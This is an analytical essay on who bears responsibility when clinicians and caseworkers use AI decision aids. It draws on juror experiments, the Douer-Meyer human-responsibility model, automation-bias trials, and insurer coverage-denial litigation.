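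The same researchers returned to the brain-bleed case in an experiment with 282 people, published in March 2026. In every version, the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleeding. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. Only 74 of 140 did so when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result.

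| What the mock jurors read about the brain bleed | Share siding with the patient | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% | 2025 |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50% | 2025 |
| AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often AI wrongly clears a scan | 33% | 2025 |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% | 2025 |
| AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% | 2026 |
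| AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 52.9% | 2026 |

Jurors judged a radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI system much more harshly than one who made the same mistake without AI. This penalty seems to have disappeared when the radiologist read the scan twice, though that comparison is between two separate experiments. The second reading did not help the patient, because the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion. Jurors appear to have rewarded evidence that the radiologist had exercised independent judgment.

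Michael Bernstein, who led the research, suspects that people think AI is "magic and gets everything perfect". Grayson Baird, a co-author, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI because the consequences of being wrong are too serious, and that patients then undergo unnecessary tests. A physician who can overrule a system but risks a lawsuit for doing so has less independence than "augmented intelligence" implies.

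The case of the patient left off the hospital's list resembles those in which AI also missed the bleed. In those cases, the AI's making the same mistake protected the radiologist only slightly, lowering the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist from 56% to 50%. Telling jurors how often the AI made that mistake helped much more. The hospital might protect its physicians in the same way by publishing how many returning patients the list usually leaves out. Having physicians nominate patients before they see the list would correspond to the radiologist's first reading, but nobody yet knows whether two readings protect a radiologist when AI has missed the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

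Two experiments used cancer treatment to test whether AI's support can protect a physician from liability. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected AI's advice before a patient came to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, recruited in 2023 and 2024. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

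In the story, AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept a standard recommendation than to reject it. The average ratings were 5.45 for accepting and 4.74 for rejecting among the Americans, 5.24 and 4.73 among the German adults, and 6.03 and 5.31 among the German physicians. When AI recommended the nonstandard dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting it about the same.

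However, a physician who rejects a standard recommendation also departs from standard care, so these pairs mix two possible faults. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose with and without AI's support is a cleaner test. Among the Americans, AI's support raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. Among the German physicians, the difference was significant only for the nonstandard dose, and among the German adults, only for the standard one. AI's agreement therefore offers some protection, but the amount depends on the treatment and on who is judging.

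Participants in all these studies judged only the physician and could not assign part of the blame to the hospital that had installed the system or the company that had built it. The results show what makes jurors judge the physician more or less harshly, but not whether they would prefer to blame someone else.

### Whom each name brings into view

"Augmented intelligence" draws attention to the physician who reviews the tool's output, because the intelligence being augmented is the physician's own. People who accept this description will probably see the tool as having little autonomy and expect the physician to answer for the result. The term leaves out the developer and the employer, who both stand to gain from the omission.

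The term "artificial intelligence" directs attention to the system, which may spare the physician some blame. But the system cannot compensate a patient or decide to show more than 40 names, and people who blame it will not necessarily blame its developer. A functional name such as "readmission-risk score" identifies no one. Tucker's fuller kind of description would name the vendor and the hospital's managers.

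The employer is the easiest of the three to overlook. Liu and Li asked only about the reviewer and the AI, and Faas and colleagues added the developer but not the organisation in charge. Yet the hospital decides how many names the physician sees and how much time there is to look for others, and those decisions largely determine whether anyone could have caught the omission. A description that named the hospital's managers would at least give the patient's relatives a reason to question them.

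These perceptions don't establish who is legally liable, or whether a change of name would alter anyone's statutory duties. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, traditional legal doctrine holds clinicians liable, but the law will have to deal with developers, manufacturers and healthcare organisations as AI becomes more autonomous. Physicians disagree about who should be liable. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that if a doctor trusted the machine and a patient died by suicide, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault".

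Elish warns that people who think they are at fault may not use the legal rights they have. A physician who has learned to regard the list as an extension of her own judgment may never ask whether the hospital or the vendor should share liability for what it left out, even where the law would not place all the blame on her.

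## How much of the decision the human makes

Relatives who blame the physician for the omitted patient assume that the physician's judgment usually affects who gets care. Whether it does is a question of causal responsibility, which doesn't depend on how anyone feels about blame. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018), engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a way to calculate this responsibility. They wanted to replace loose phrases such as "human in the loop" with an estimate of how much a person adds to what a person and a machine do together.

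### Calculating the human share

Their measure is based on how well an observer who knows the system's output can predict what the person will do. By this measure, the person makes none of the decision if the observer always predicts correctly, and all of it if knowing the output doesn't help the observer at all.

The human share is H(X|Y) / H(X), where X is the human's choice and Y is the system's output. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. H(X) is the uncertainty about the human's choice before the observer knows the output, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(X|Y) equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the choice and the output together.

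Suppose the physician can choose any 40 of the 400 inpatients for follow-up care. For each patient, X is whether the physician chooses them and Y is whether the tool lists them. The physician chooses one patient in ten, so H(X) is −(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9), or 0.469 bits. The tool also lists one in ten, so H(Y) is the same.

If 36 of the physician's 40 patients come from the list, the four groups in the table, as fractions of 400, are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.89. Multiplying each fraction by its base-2 logarithm, adding the results and reversing the sign gives an H(X,Y) of 0.595 bits. The other column shows the same calculation for a physician who takes only 30 names from the list.

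| | 36 names from the list | 30 names from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Listed and chosen | 36 patients | 30 patients |
| Listed but not chosen | 4 | 10 |
| Chosen but not listed | 4 | 10 |
| Neither listed nor chosen | 356 | 350 |
| H(X,Y) | 0.595 bits | 0.715 bits |
| Remaining uncertainty, after subtracting H(Y) of 0.469 | 0.126 bits | 0.246 bits |
| Human share, after dividing by H(X) of 0.469 | 27% | 52% |

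Replacing a tenth of the list gives the physician a 27% share of the decision, and replacing a quarter gives 52%. These shares are larger than the proportion of names changed because neither the tool nor the physician picks most of the 400 patients. Those patients are easy to predict, so a few changes account for much of the uncertainty about who is picked.

### How skill affects the share

Douer and Meyer worked out how large the share should be using signal detection theory, which describes how well a person or machine can tell two kinds of case apart when the evidence is ambiguous. In the hospital, the evidence would form two overlapping bell curves, one for patients who will return and another, lower on the risk scale, for those who won't. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime").

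At a d' of 0, the curves coincide and the evidence is useless. Someone who draws the line midway between the averages gets 69% of each kind of case right at a d' of 1.0, and 87% at 2.3. If the bell curves have equal width, a d' of 1.0 corresponds to a C-statistic of about 0.76, almost the same as the Houston readmission model's 0.77, and a d' of 2.3 corresponds to about 0.95.

The model assumes a perfectly rational reviewer, who relies more on whichever source is better. The human's share of the decision therefore falls as the system improves relative to the human. Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that classifies targets and involves an operator before or during an attack. The operator's share drops below 20% when the system's d' is more than twice the operator's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times the operator's.

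Yet this operator makes the final decision on every target and can overrule the system in either direction. A person can have full authority over a decision and almost no influence on it, so saying "the human decides" doesn't mean that the human's judgment affects much.

The share is also the same whether the operator must approve each attack or only has a chance to veto it, as long as the operator makes the same choices. In the AMA's billing grades, a similar difference separates Level I from Level II of autonomous software. But the model leaves out time and effort. A busy physician might fail to veto an action that she would not have approved if asked.

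A reviewer can keep a larger share of the decision if they have information the system lacks. The weapon example assumes that the operator and the system observe unrelated properties of the target, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signals. A physician who reads the same records as the readmission tool has less to add than that operator, unless she knows something the records don't contain, such as that a patient's daughter is about to move in.

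### Students, rectangles and a coloured light

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors in a factory, accepting or rejecting each item in a series of rectangles. Defective items, 40% of the total, tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how an automatic classifier had judged the item. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one.

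Douer and Meyer gave half the students a d' of 1.0 and the other half a d' of 2.3 by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Each student did 100 trials with a weak classifier and 100 with a strong one, with the first 50 in each set mainly for practice. The table compares the human share that would have produced the best results with the share the students took, and shows the combined sensitivity of student and classifier.

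| Student's d' | Classifier's d' | Optimal human share | Measured human share | Best possible joint d' | Joint d' achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The weak students with the strong classifier took almost four times the share of the decision that they should have. The students and classifier together had a d' of 2.0, lower than the classifier's 2.3 alone, so the students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the classifier's light.

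These students had noticed that the classifier was good. They rated their own contribution at 2.5 out of 7 when they used it, compared with 4.3 when they used the weak one. They also became more willing to reject an item when the light was red, but adjusted only about half as much as they should have. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students overestimated their own ability. People can apparently know that a machine is better than they are and still overrule it too often.

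In another experiment, 30 students with a d' of 1.0 used two classifiers that both had a d' of 2.3. One classifier weighted the two kinds of mistake as the students' scoring rules did. Douer and Meyer set the other to let almost no defects through. It flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of intact ones, so a flagged item was about as likely to be intact as defective.

With the matching classifier, the optimal human share was again 12%, and the students took 43%, close to the 46% in the earlier experiment. With the overcautious classifier, the optimal share was 73% and they took 85%. Their share roughly doubled, but the joint d' was only 1.0, compared with 2.0 for the matching classifier. Most of that loss came from the overcautious classifier, because even a perfect reviewer could have reached only 1.4 with it.

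A large human share of the decision may therefore mean that the machine isn't helping much. If a vendor worried about lawsuits made the readmission tool flag 250 of the 400 inpatients, the physicians' share would rise because they would have to do most of the sorting themselves.

Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. But the model predicted the size of the share much less accurately when a weak human used a strong, matching classifier, a situation that becomes more common as AI improves. The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right. A physician may wait 30 days to learn whether a patient returned, and may never learn whether a phone call prevented a return, so physicians have less opportunity to discover that they overrule a tool too often.

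### Independence and good judgment

A physician can get a high human share by making changes at random, so a high share doesn't prove careful review. Suppose 12 of the 40 listed patients will return within 30 days, as the earlier estimate for a model of Houston's accuracy suggested, along with 22 of the 360 unlisted ones.

| What the physician does | Human share | Returning patients who get follow-up care, on average |
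|---|---|---|
| Accepts the whole list | 0% | 12 |
| Replaces 4 names at random | 27% | 11 |
| Replaces 10 names at random | 52% | 9.6 |
| Ignores the list and draws 40 names by lot | 100% | 3.4 |

The physician who draws lots has the highest possible human share without exercising any judgment, and helps the fewest returning patients.

Greater skill can lower the physician's score. Imagine a physician who reads all 400 records and chooses her patients before opening the tool's list, and 36 of her choices are also on it. Her share is 27%, the same as that of a colleague who accepted the list and replaced four names at random. If she and the tool both become more accurate, they will agree more often and her share will fall, even though she would make the same choices without the tool.

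The share also doesn't reflect how much a change matters. Replacing one name gives a share of 9%, even if the change saves a life, while ten pointless changes give 52%. A reviewer who did the opposite of every yes-or-no recommendation would have a share of 0%, because an observer could predict every choice from the system's output.

The formula therefore measures how independent a person's choices are of the output, not how good they are. Douer and Meyer propose it as a measure of how meaningful a person's involvement is, but a high score can overstate that. A low score is a useful warning that an observer could largely predict the reviewer's choices from the output. But when those choices match the output, a low score doesn't show whether the reviewer is approving it unread or reaching the same conclusions independently. To find out, the hospital would have to record the physician's choices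 before showing her the list.

### Judging a single decision

The formula also needs many cases, collected while the person and the system stay much the same, so it cannot settle an argument about one patient. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, consider single decisions. Their first example is the bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion in 2011 through one trader's unauthorised deals, after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The bank's chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer question whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning, since many warning systems produce a lot of false alarms.

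For a single decision, they separate the person's share in assessing the situation from the quality of the action. The share depends on what the person would estimate from all the available information, from their own information alone, and from the system's alone. The closer the estimate from all the information is to the one from the system's alone, the smaller the human share. If the person's own information and the system's lead to the same estimate, the share is 50%. This is fairer than the original formula to the physician who independently agrees with the tool, because agreement no longer pushes her share towards zero.

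The other score rates how reasonable the person's action was, given everything they knew at the time. The best available action scores 100%. An action whose expected benefit is one unit lower scores 37%, and one that is two units lower scores 14%. The score therefore depends heavily on the units used to measure benefits and harms, so a lawyer for either side could argue for a scale that favors their client.

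These scores come closer to what the omitted patient's relatives want to know. But investigators can rarely discover what probabilities a physician had in mind, so they have to work out what a rational physician would have concluded. The score for reasonableness also takes the physician's information as given. If she never saw the patient's record, she might score 100% for not arranging a phone call, and the relatives would still need to ask who decided what she saw.

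### When the system selects what the reviewer sees

So far the physician has been free to choose any of the 400 inpatients. Suppose instead she reads only the 40 names on the list, and the follow-up staff can take only 20 patients. She picks the 20 with the highest risk scores. Her share of that decision depends on which patients and outputs an auditor includes in the calculation.

| Patients the auditor counts | What the auditor treats as the output | Human share |
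|---|---|---|
| The 40 on the list | Whether the tool listed the patient | 100% |
| All 400 | Whether the tool listed the patient | 35% |
| All 400 | Each patient's risk score | 0% |

If the auditor counts only the listed patients, the tool's output is the same for all of them, so it can't predict the physician's choice, and that choice appears to be entirely human. An auditor who counts all 400 patients will see that the tool had already excluded most of them, and one who includes the scores will see that the physician simply followed the ranking.

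The original model supports the last of these calculations. In the model's general form, the output includes all the data the system gathered, its analysis and any action it proposed, which covers the first three of the four stages of automation. The shorter formula is enough for the factory experiment, because the students saw only a red or green light from the classifier. A vendor wanting to advertise a high level of human control could report the 100% figure, so anyone given such a figure should ask what it covers.

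The full formula still leaves out the effect of the managers' rule of showing 40 names. Entropy depends on what varies from case to case, and this rule never varies, so it adds nothing to the system's side of the calculation even though it determines whom the physician considers. The formula also treats the 360 unlisted patients as people the physician decided not to help, when she made no decision about them.

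Suppose the physician talks to all 40 listed patients, ignores their scores and picks 20 on her own judgment. Her share is 35%, even with the scores included, but this measures only how she uses the options she is given, not whom she would have picked from the full ward. To find that out, the hospital could sometimes give physicians a random sample of records instead of the list and compare their choices with the tool's.

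### When the machine outperforms the reviewer

The gap in ability that Douer and Meyer created in the laboratory now exists in parts of medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study published in *Science* that October, in which Microsoft tested its diagnostic system MAI-DxO against generalist physicians on simulated cases. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that on 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system made the correct diagnosis 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for physicians with reference materials. On 325 cases of patients admitted through emergency departments, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

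UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the physicians worked alone, and that Microsoft did not include the specialists or teams who usually handle such complex cases in hospitals. The gap could be much smaller for a specialist reviewer. However, the language model GPT-5 got 78.9% of the complex cases right with only a short prompt and without Microsoft's additional software, so generalists who consult an ordinary chatbot may already be working with a system that is better at this task than they are.

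If we assume, as a rough approximation, that physicians' mistakes are unrelated to the system's, then in about 6 of every 100 complex cases the physician would be right and the system wrong, and in about 53 the system would be right and the physician wrong. For emergency cases, the figures would be about 9 and 43. The real figures for useful corrections are probably lower, because a case the system gets wrong is likely to be hard for a physician too.

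A physician who always insisted on her own diagnosis would have a large share of the decisions, but would lower accuracy on the complex cases from 83% to 36%. If she overruled the system only in the 6 cases where she was right and it was wrong, she would raise accuracy to 89%. Her share of the decisions would be much smaller but far more valuable. To recognise those 6 cases, she would need something that distinguished them from the 53 where the system was right and she was wrong, such as an examination finding the system had missed or a question it had not asked.

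She may have trouble getting that information, because MAI-DxO also directs the investigation. According to CNA's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, the system selects the questions for the patient, the tests to order and the next step after each result. A physician who reviewed only its conclusion would mostly be reading answers to questions the system chose. She could ask different questions or order more tests, but a hospital would have a financial reason to discourage her, because the tests MAI-DxO chose cost an estimated half to one third as much as those the physicians chose.

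A readmission tool with a C-statistic of 0.77 is about as sensitive as the weak classifier in the factory experiment. The optimal human share in that experiment was 69% for a student of the same ability with separate information. The figure for a real ward would differ, but physicians who know things that aren't in the records should probably have a substantial influence on who gets follow-up care. A reviewer of MAI-DxO's diagnoses should probably have much less influence. The right amount for either task will change when somebody updates the model.

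A fixed human share or rate of overruling therefore cannot serve as a general standard of oversight. If the hospital required physicians to change ten names on every list, it could report a human share of 52%. But if physicians had no good reason for their changes, two or three more returning patients per list would go without follow-up care. The hospital would learn more by tracking whether the patients physicians add return more often than those they remove.

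If "augmented" means that the human's judgment determines much of the result, the word will accurately describe fewer systems as they improve. It could instead mean only that a person achieves more with the machine. It could then apply even when the human share is tiny, as with Ashby's crane, whose engine supplies nearly all the force, but patients couldn't infer from the word that a physician's judgment had much effect on their care.

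Douer and Meyer think organisations will have to choose between letting very capable systems work with little human involvement and accepting worse performance to keep people involved. They warn against a compromise in which a person stays in the process only to satisfy a rule, because that person may face legal liability and self-blame for results they hardly influenced. A hospital that accepts worse performance to keep a physician involved should measure how much worse the performance is and tell its patients.

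## What human review achieves in tests and in use

A hospital that puts a physician in charge of the readmission list relies on her to notice when the tool is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough, makes her less likely to do so. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong output, such as giving the last appointment to a patient whose high score came from a mistake in the record. An omission error is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, such as sending a recently widowed man home without follow-up care because he isn't on the list.

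Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In a 1999 experiment cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Skitka and colleagues gave university students a simulated flight task. They followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject advice from a machine that is more reliable than their own judgment. An experiment in which the advice is always wrong will detect over-reliance on the machine but not algorithm aversion.

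### Wrong advice in experiments

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians got sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

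Physicians given sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the second group scored only about 62% on the other three. The training therefore did not protect them from bad advice. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than none.

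An experiment with caseworkers does allow that comparison. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 people from nonprofits in Los Angeles who help clients apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. Thirty-one worked alone, and the rest saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they controlled how many were right.

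| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 57.1% |
| 80% to 93% | 73.2% |
| 96% to 100% | 76.3% |

A wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that caseworkers found easiest on their own, but even the worst chatbots raised the average score by 8 points. Caseworkers with nearly perfect suggestions scored about 20 points less than they would have by copying every one. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% correctly. Caseworkers accepted too many wrong suggestions and too few right ones, so telling them to be more or less sceptical would fix one problem and worsen the other.

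Experience helps radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions, but even very experienced ones were much less accurate in one test when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, probably far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. Clinicians diagnosing autism showed a smaller gap in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, with 62.5% correct when the software was right and 40.0% when it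 was wrong.

Most physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, whatever they thought of AI or its reliability, gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. This is another reason to doubt that renaming AI would improve checking, since a new name would have to work by changing such attitudes.

Reviewers may also lack the information they need to object. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. Participants followed the advice about 55% of the time, whether it came from a system designed to be fair or one that discriminated. A recruiter who sees one recommendation at a time has little chance of noticing discrimination that appears only across hundreds of applicants. Asking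 them to review each case more carefully would probably not prevent it.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, where review matters most.

### Whether the pair beats its better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while MIT Sloan lists creating content among the tasks where combinations do well. Combinations tended to outperform the better partner when that was the human, but did worse when it was the AI.

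A person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than they would unaided. Caseworkers with good chatbots did so when their accuracy rose from 49% to 76%. Supporters of the term "augmented" can fairly say that the chatbots augmented these caseworkers, though critics can reply that the chatbot alone would have given clients more right answers.

The experiments in the analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's models existed, so the average is now mostly of historical interest. The pattern behind it is more worrying, because AI now outperforms its human partner on more tasks. Early trials with a newer model, GPT-4, had mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in one trial, although the model did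 well alone. A later trial, on patient care tasks, found a modest improvement.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues argue that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled and found that only ten gave any participants feedback on whether their answers were right. The typical participant had one session of about 30 cases and no practice.

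Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its output. Pairs with explanations but no feedback did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations, while pairs with both did better by 0.30, though the confidence interval for the second figure includes zero. Perhaps people can't tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one until they see how cases turn out. But none of the studies randomly varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result. If Berger and colleagues are right, the reasons beside each name on the readmission list could do harm unless physicians also learn which patients returned.

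### Advice aimed at people's mistakes

Designers usually train software to be as accurate as possible on its own, then show its output to a person. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested whether advice works better when it targets the cases people are likely to get wrong.

In an online experiment, 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants. Participants knew the role each applicant wanted, while the software had only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, so participants needed no help with them, but only 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants were good. Someone who made perfect use of only the role or only the personality type would decide correctly 76% of the time.

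| Advice given | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The most accurate advice for all applicants | 76.2% |
| The most accurate advice for sales and communications applicants | 81.6% |
| Advice for all applicants, withheld where the role could change the answer | 78.8% |
| Advice for sales and communications applicants, withheld in the same way | 80.1% |

The most successful advice was calculated without considering engineers, so it recommended against hiring one personality type that was good mainly among engineers. Always following it would have produced no better results than the standard advice, but participants often overruled it for engineers, where they knew better. A perfectly rational person would have done best with the last version in the table. Real participants did slightly better with the simpler version, though that difference could be due to chance.

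The readmission tool could work similarly. It could list patients whom physicians tend to overlook, instead of the 40 at highest risk, many of whom a physician would pick anyway. The hospital would first have to record whom physicians choose without the tool and which of those choices turn out to be mistakes. Unlike a hospital, McLaughlin and Spiess knew exactly what their participants knew and which applicants were good.

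### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial with good results for AI-supported review was in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every scan in the group without AI. In the other group, the software assigned each scan to one radiologist or two and helped them find suspicious areas.

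Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. With or without AI, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women who didn't have cancer, so the rate of false alarms was the same.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded. ecancer reported that AI "reduces" these diagnoses by 12%, but the trial did not establish a reduction.

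Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Two radiologists would normally make 200 readings of 100 scans. A 44% cut leaves 112, so roughly 88 scans were read once and 12 twice. For the 88, the software assisted the first radiologist and replaced the second, so it would be accurate to say both that AI augmented radiologists' work and that it replaced some of it.

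The trial is consistent with the experiment in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions. Radiologists in Sweden may have followed some wrong ones too, but the arrangement as a whole still found more cancers. The software changed how much human attention each woman's scan received, but at least one radiologist looked at every scan. The readmission list lacks this protection, because the physician sees only 40 of 400 patients.

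Gommers and colleagues did not test AI alone, so their results don't show how much the radiologists added. The results also don't separate the benefit of sorting the scans from the benefit of pointing out suspicious areas.

### Child protection

A trial in a US county provides better evidence of what people add. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of about five social workers who meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 cases. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions about these families and were free to ignore it.

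Children whose cases came with a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that, with the score, the teams did not have to search through family history and could discuss what had recently changed. A family with a long record might already be getting help, while a new adult in the home might make a low-scoring child unsafe.

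Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain, because legal and practical obstacles prevented them from having a comparison group in which the algorithm made the decisions. They think it helped that workers had information the software lacked, understood what went into the score and discussed each case as a group. The physician with the readmission list usually has information the software lacks too, but may not understand what went into the score or discuss each case with a group.

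Another field trial found no sign that physicians were copying AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes from visits with and without the chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. This is some evidence against automation bias, but the notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored the chatbot.

### Health insurers' coverage reviews

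Experiments can give reviewers conditions they won't have at work. Many American health insurers use software when deciding what care to pay for, so their decisions provide a test of human review under commercial pressure. The best-known tool, nH Predict, belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

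Patients' families sued UnitedHealth over the tool in November 2023. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, describes the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Gene Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

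According to the newsletter, naviHealth's internal documents show a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If that account is right, reviewers could see the prediction and formally made the decision, but they had little freedom to disagree.

In a separate suit, patients allege that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx that let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second, which is too fast to read a patient's file. In October 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

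The families suing UnitedHealth say that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned, but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. More reliable figures come from the inspector general of the US health department, who examined requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. Nineteen private Medicare insurers denied 12% of requests, and patients or their care providers appealed 18% of the denials, according to PALTmed (2026). The insurers reversed 95% of those they reviewed on appeal. Of every 100 denials, about 17 were reversed and 82 were never appealed.

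naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that decided for themselves and 9% for other contractors, as the AHA, a hospital association, reports. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal, according to HHS OIG, the inspector general's office. LeadingAge, which speaks for care providers, blames naviHealth's algorithms. The figures don't establish that. The reversal rate for naviHealth was barely higher than the overall rate, and the comparison doesn't separate decisions made with AI from those made without it. Patients are also more likely to appeal denials that look wrong, so one can't assume that 95% of all denials were mistakes.

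Insurers' associations dispute the criticism. In MedCity News (2026), the Better Medicare Alliance says the data are old and insurers have since dropped about 6.5 million requirements for advance approval. AHIP says the inspector general ignored wide differences in the cost and quality of nursing facilities. UnitedHealth is contesting the families' suit. A judge let their breach-of-contract claims proceed in 2025, and in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to disclose whether it had designed nH Predict to replace doctors. As of October 2026, no court had decided who was responsible for the denials. The families in the named cases had paid about $220,000 themselves.

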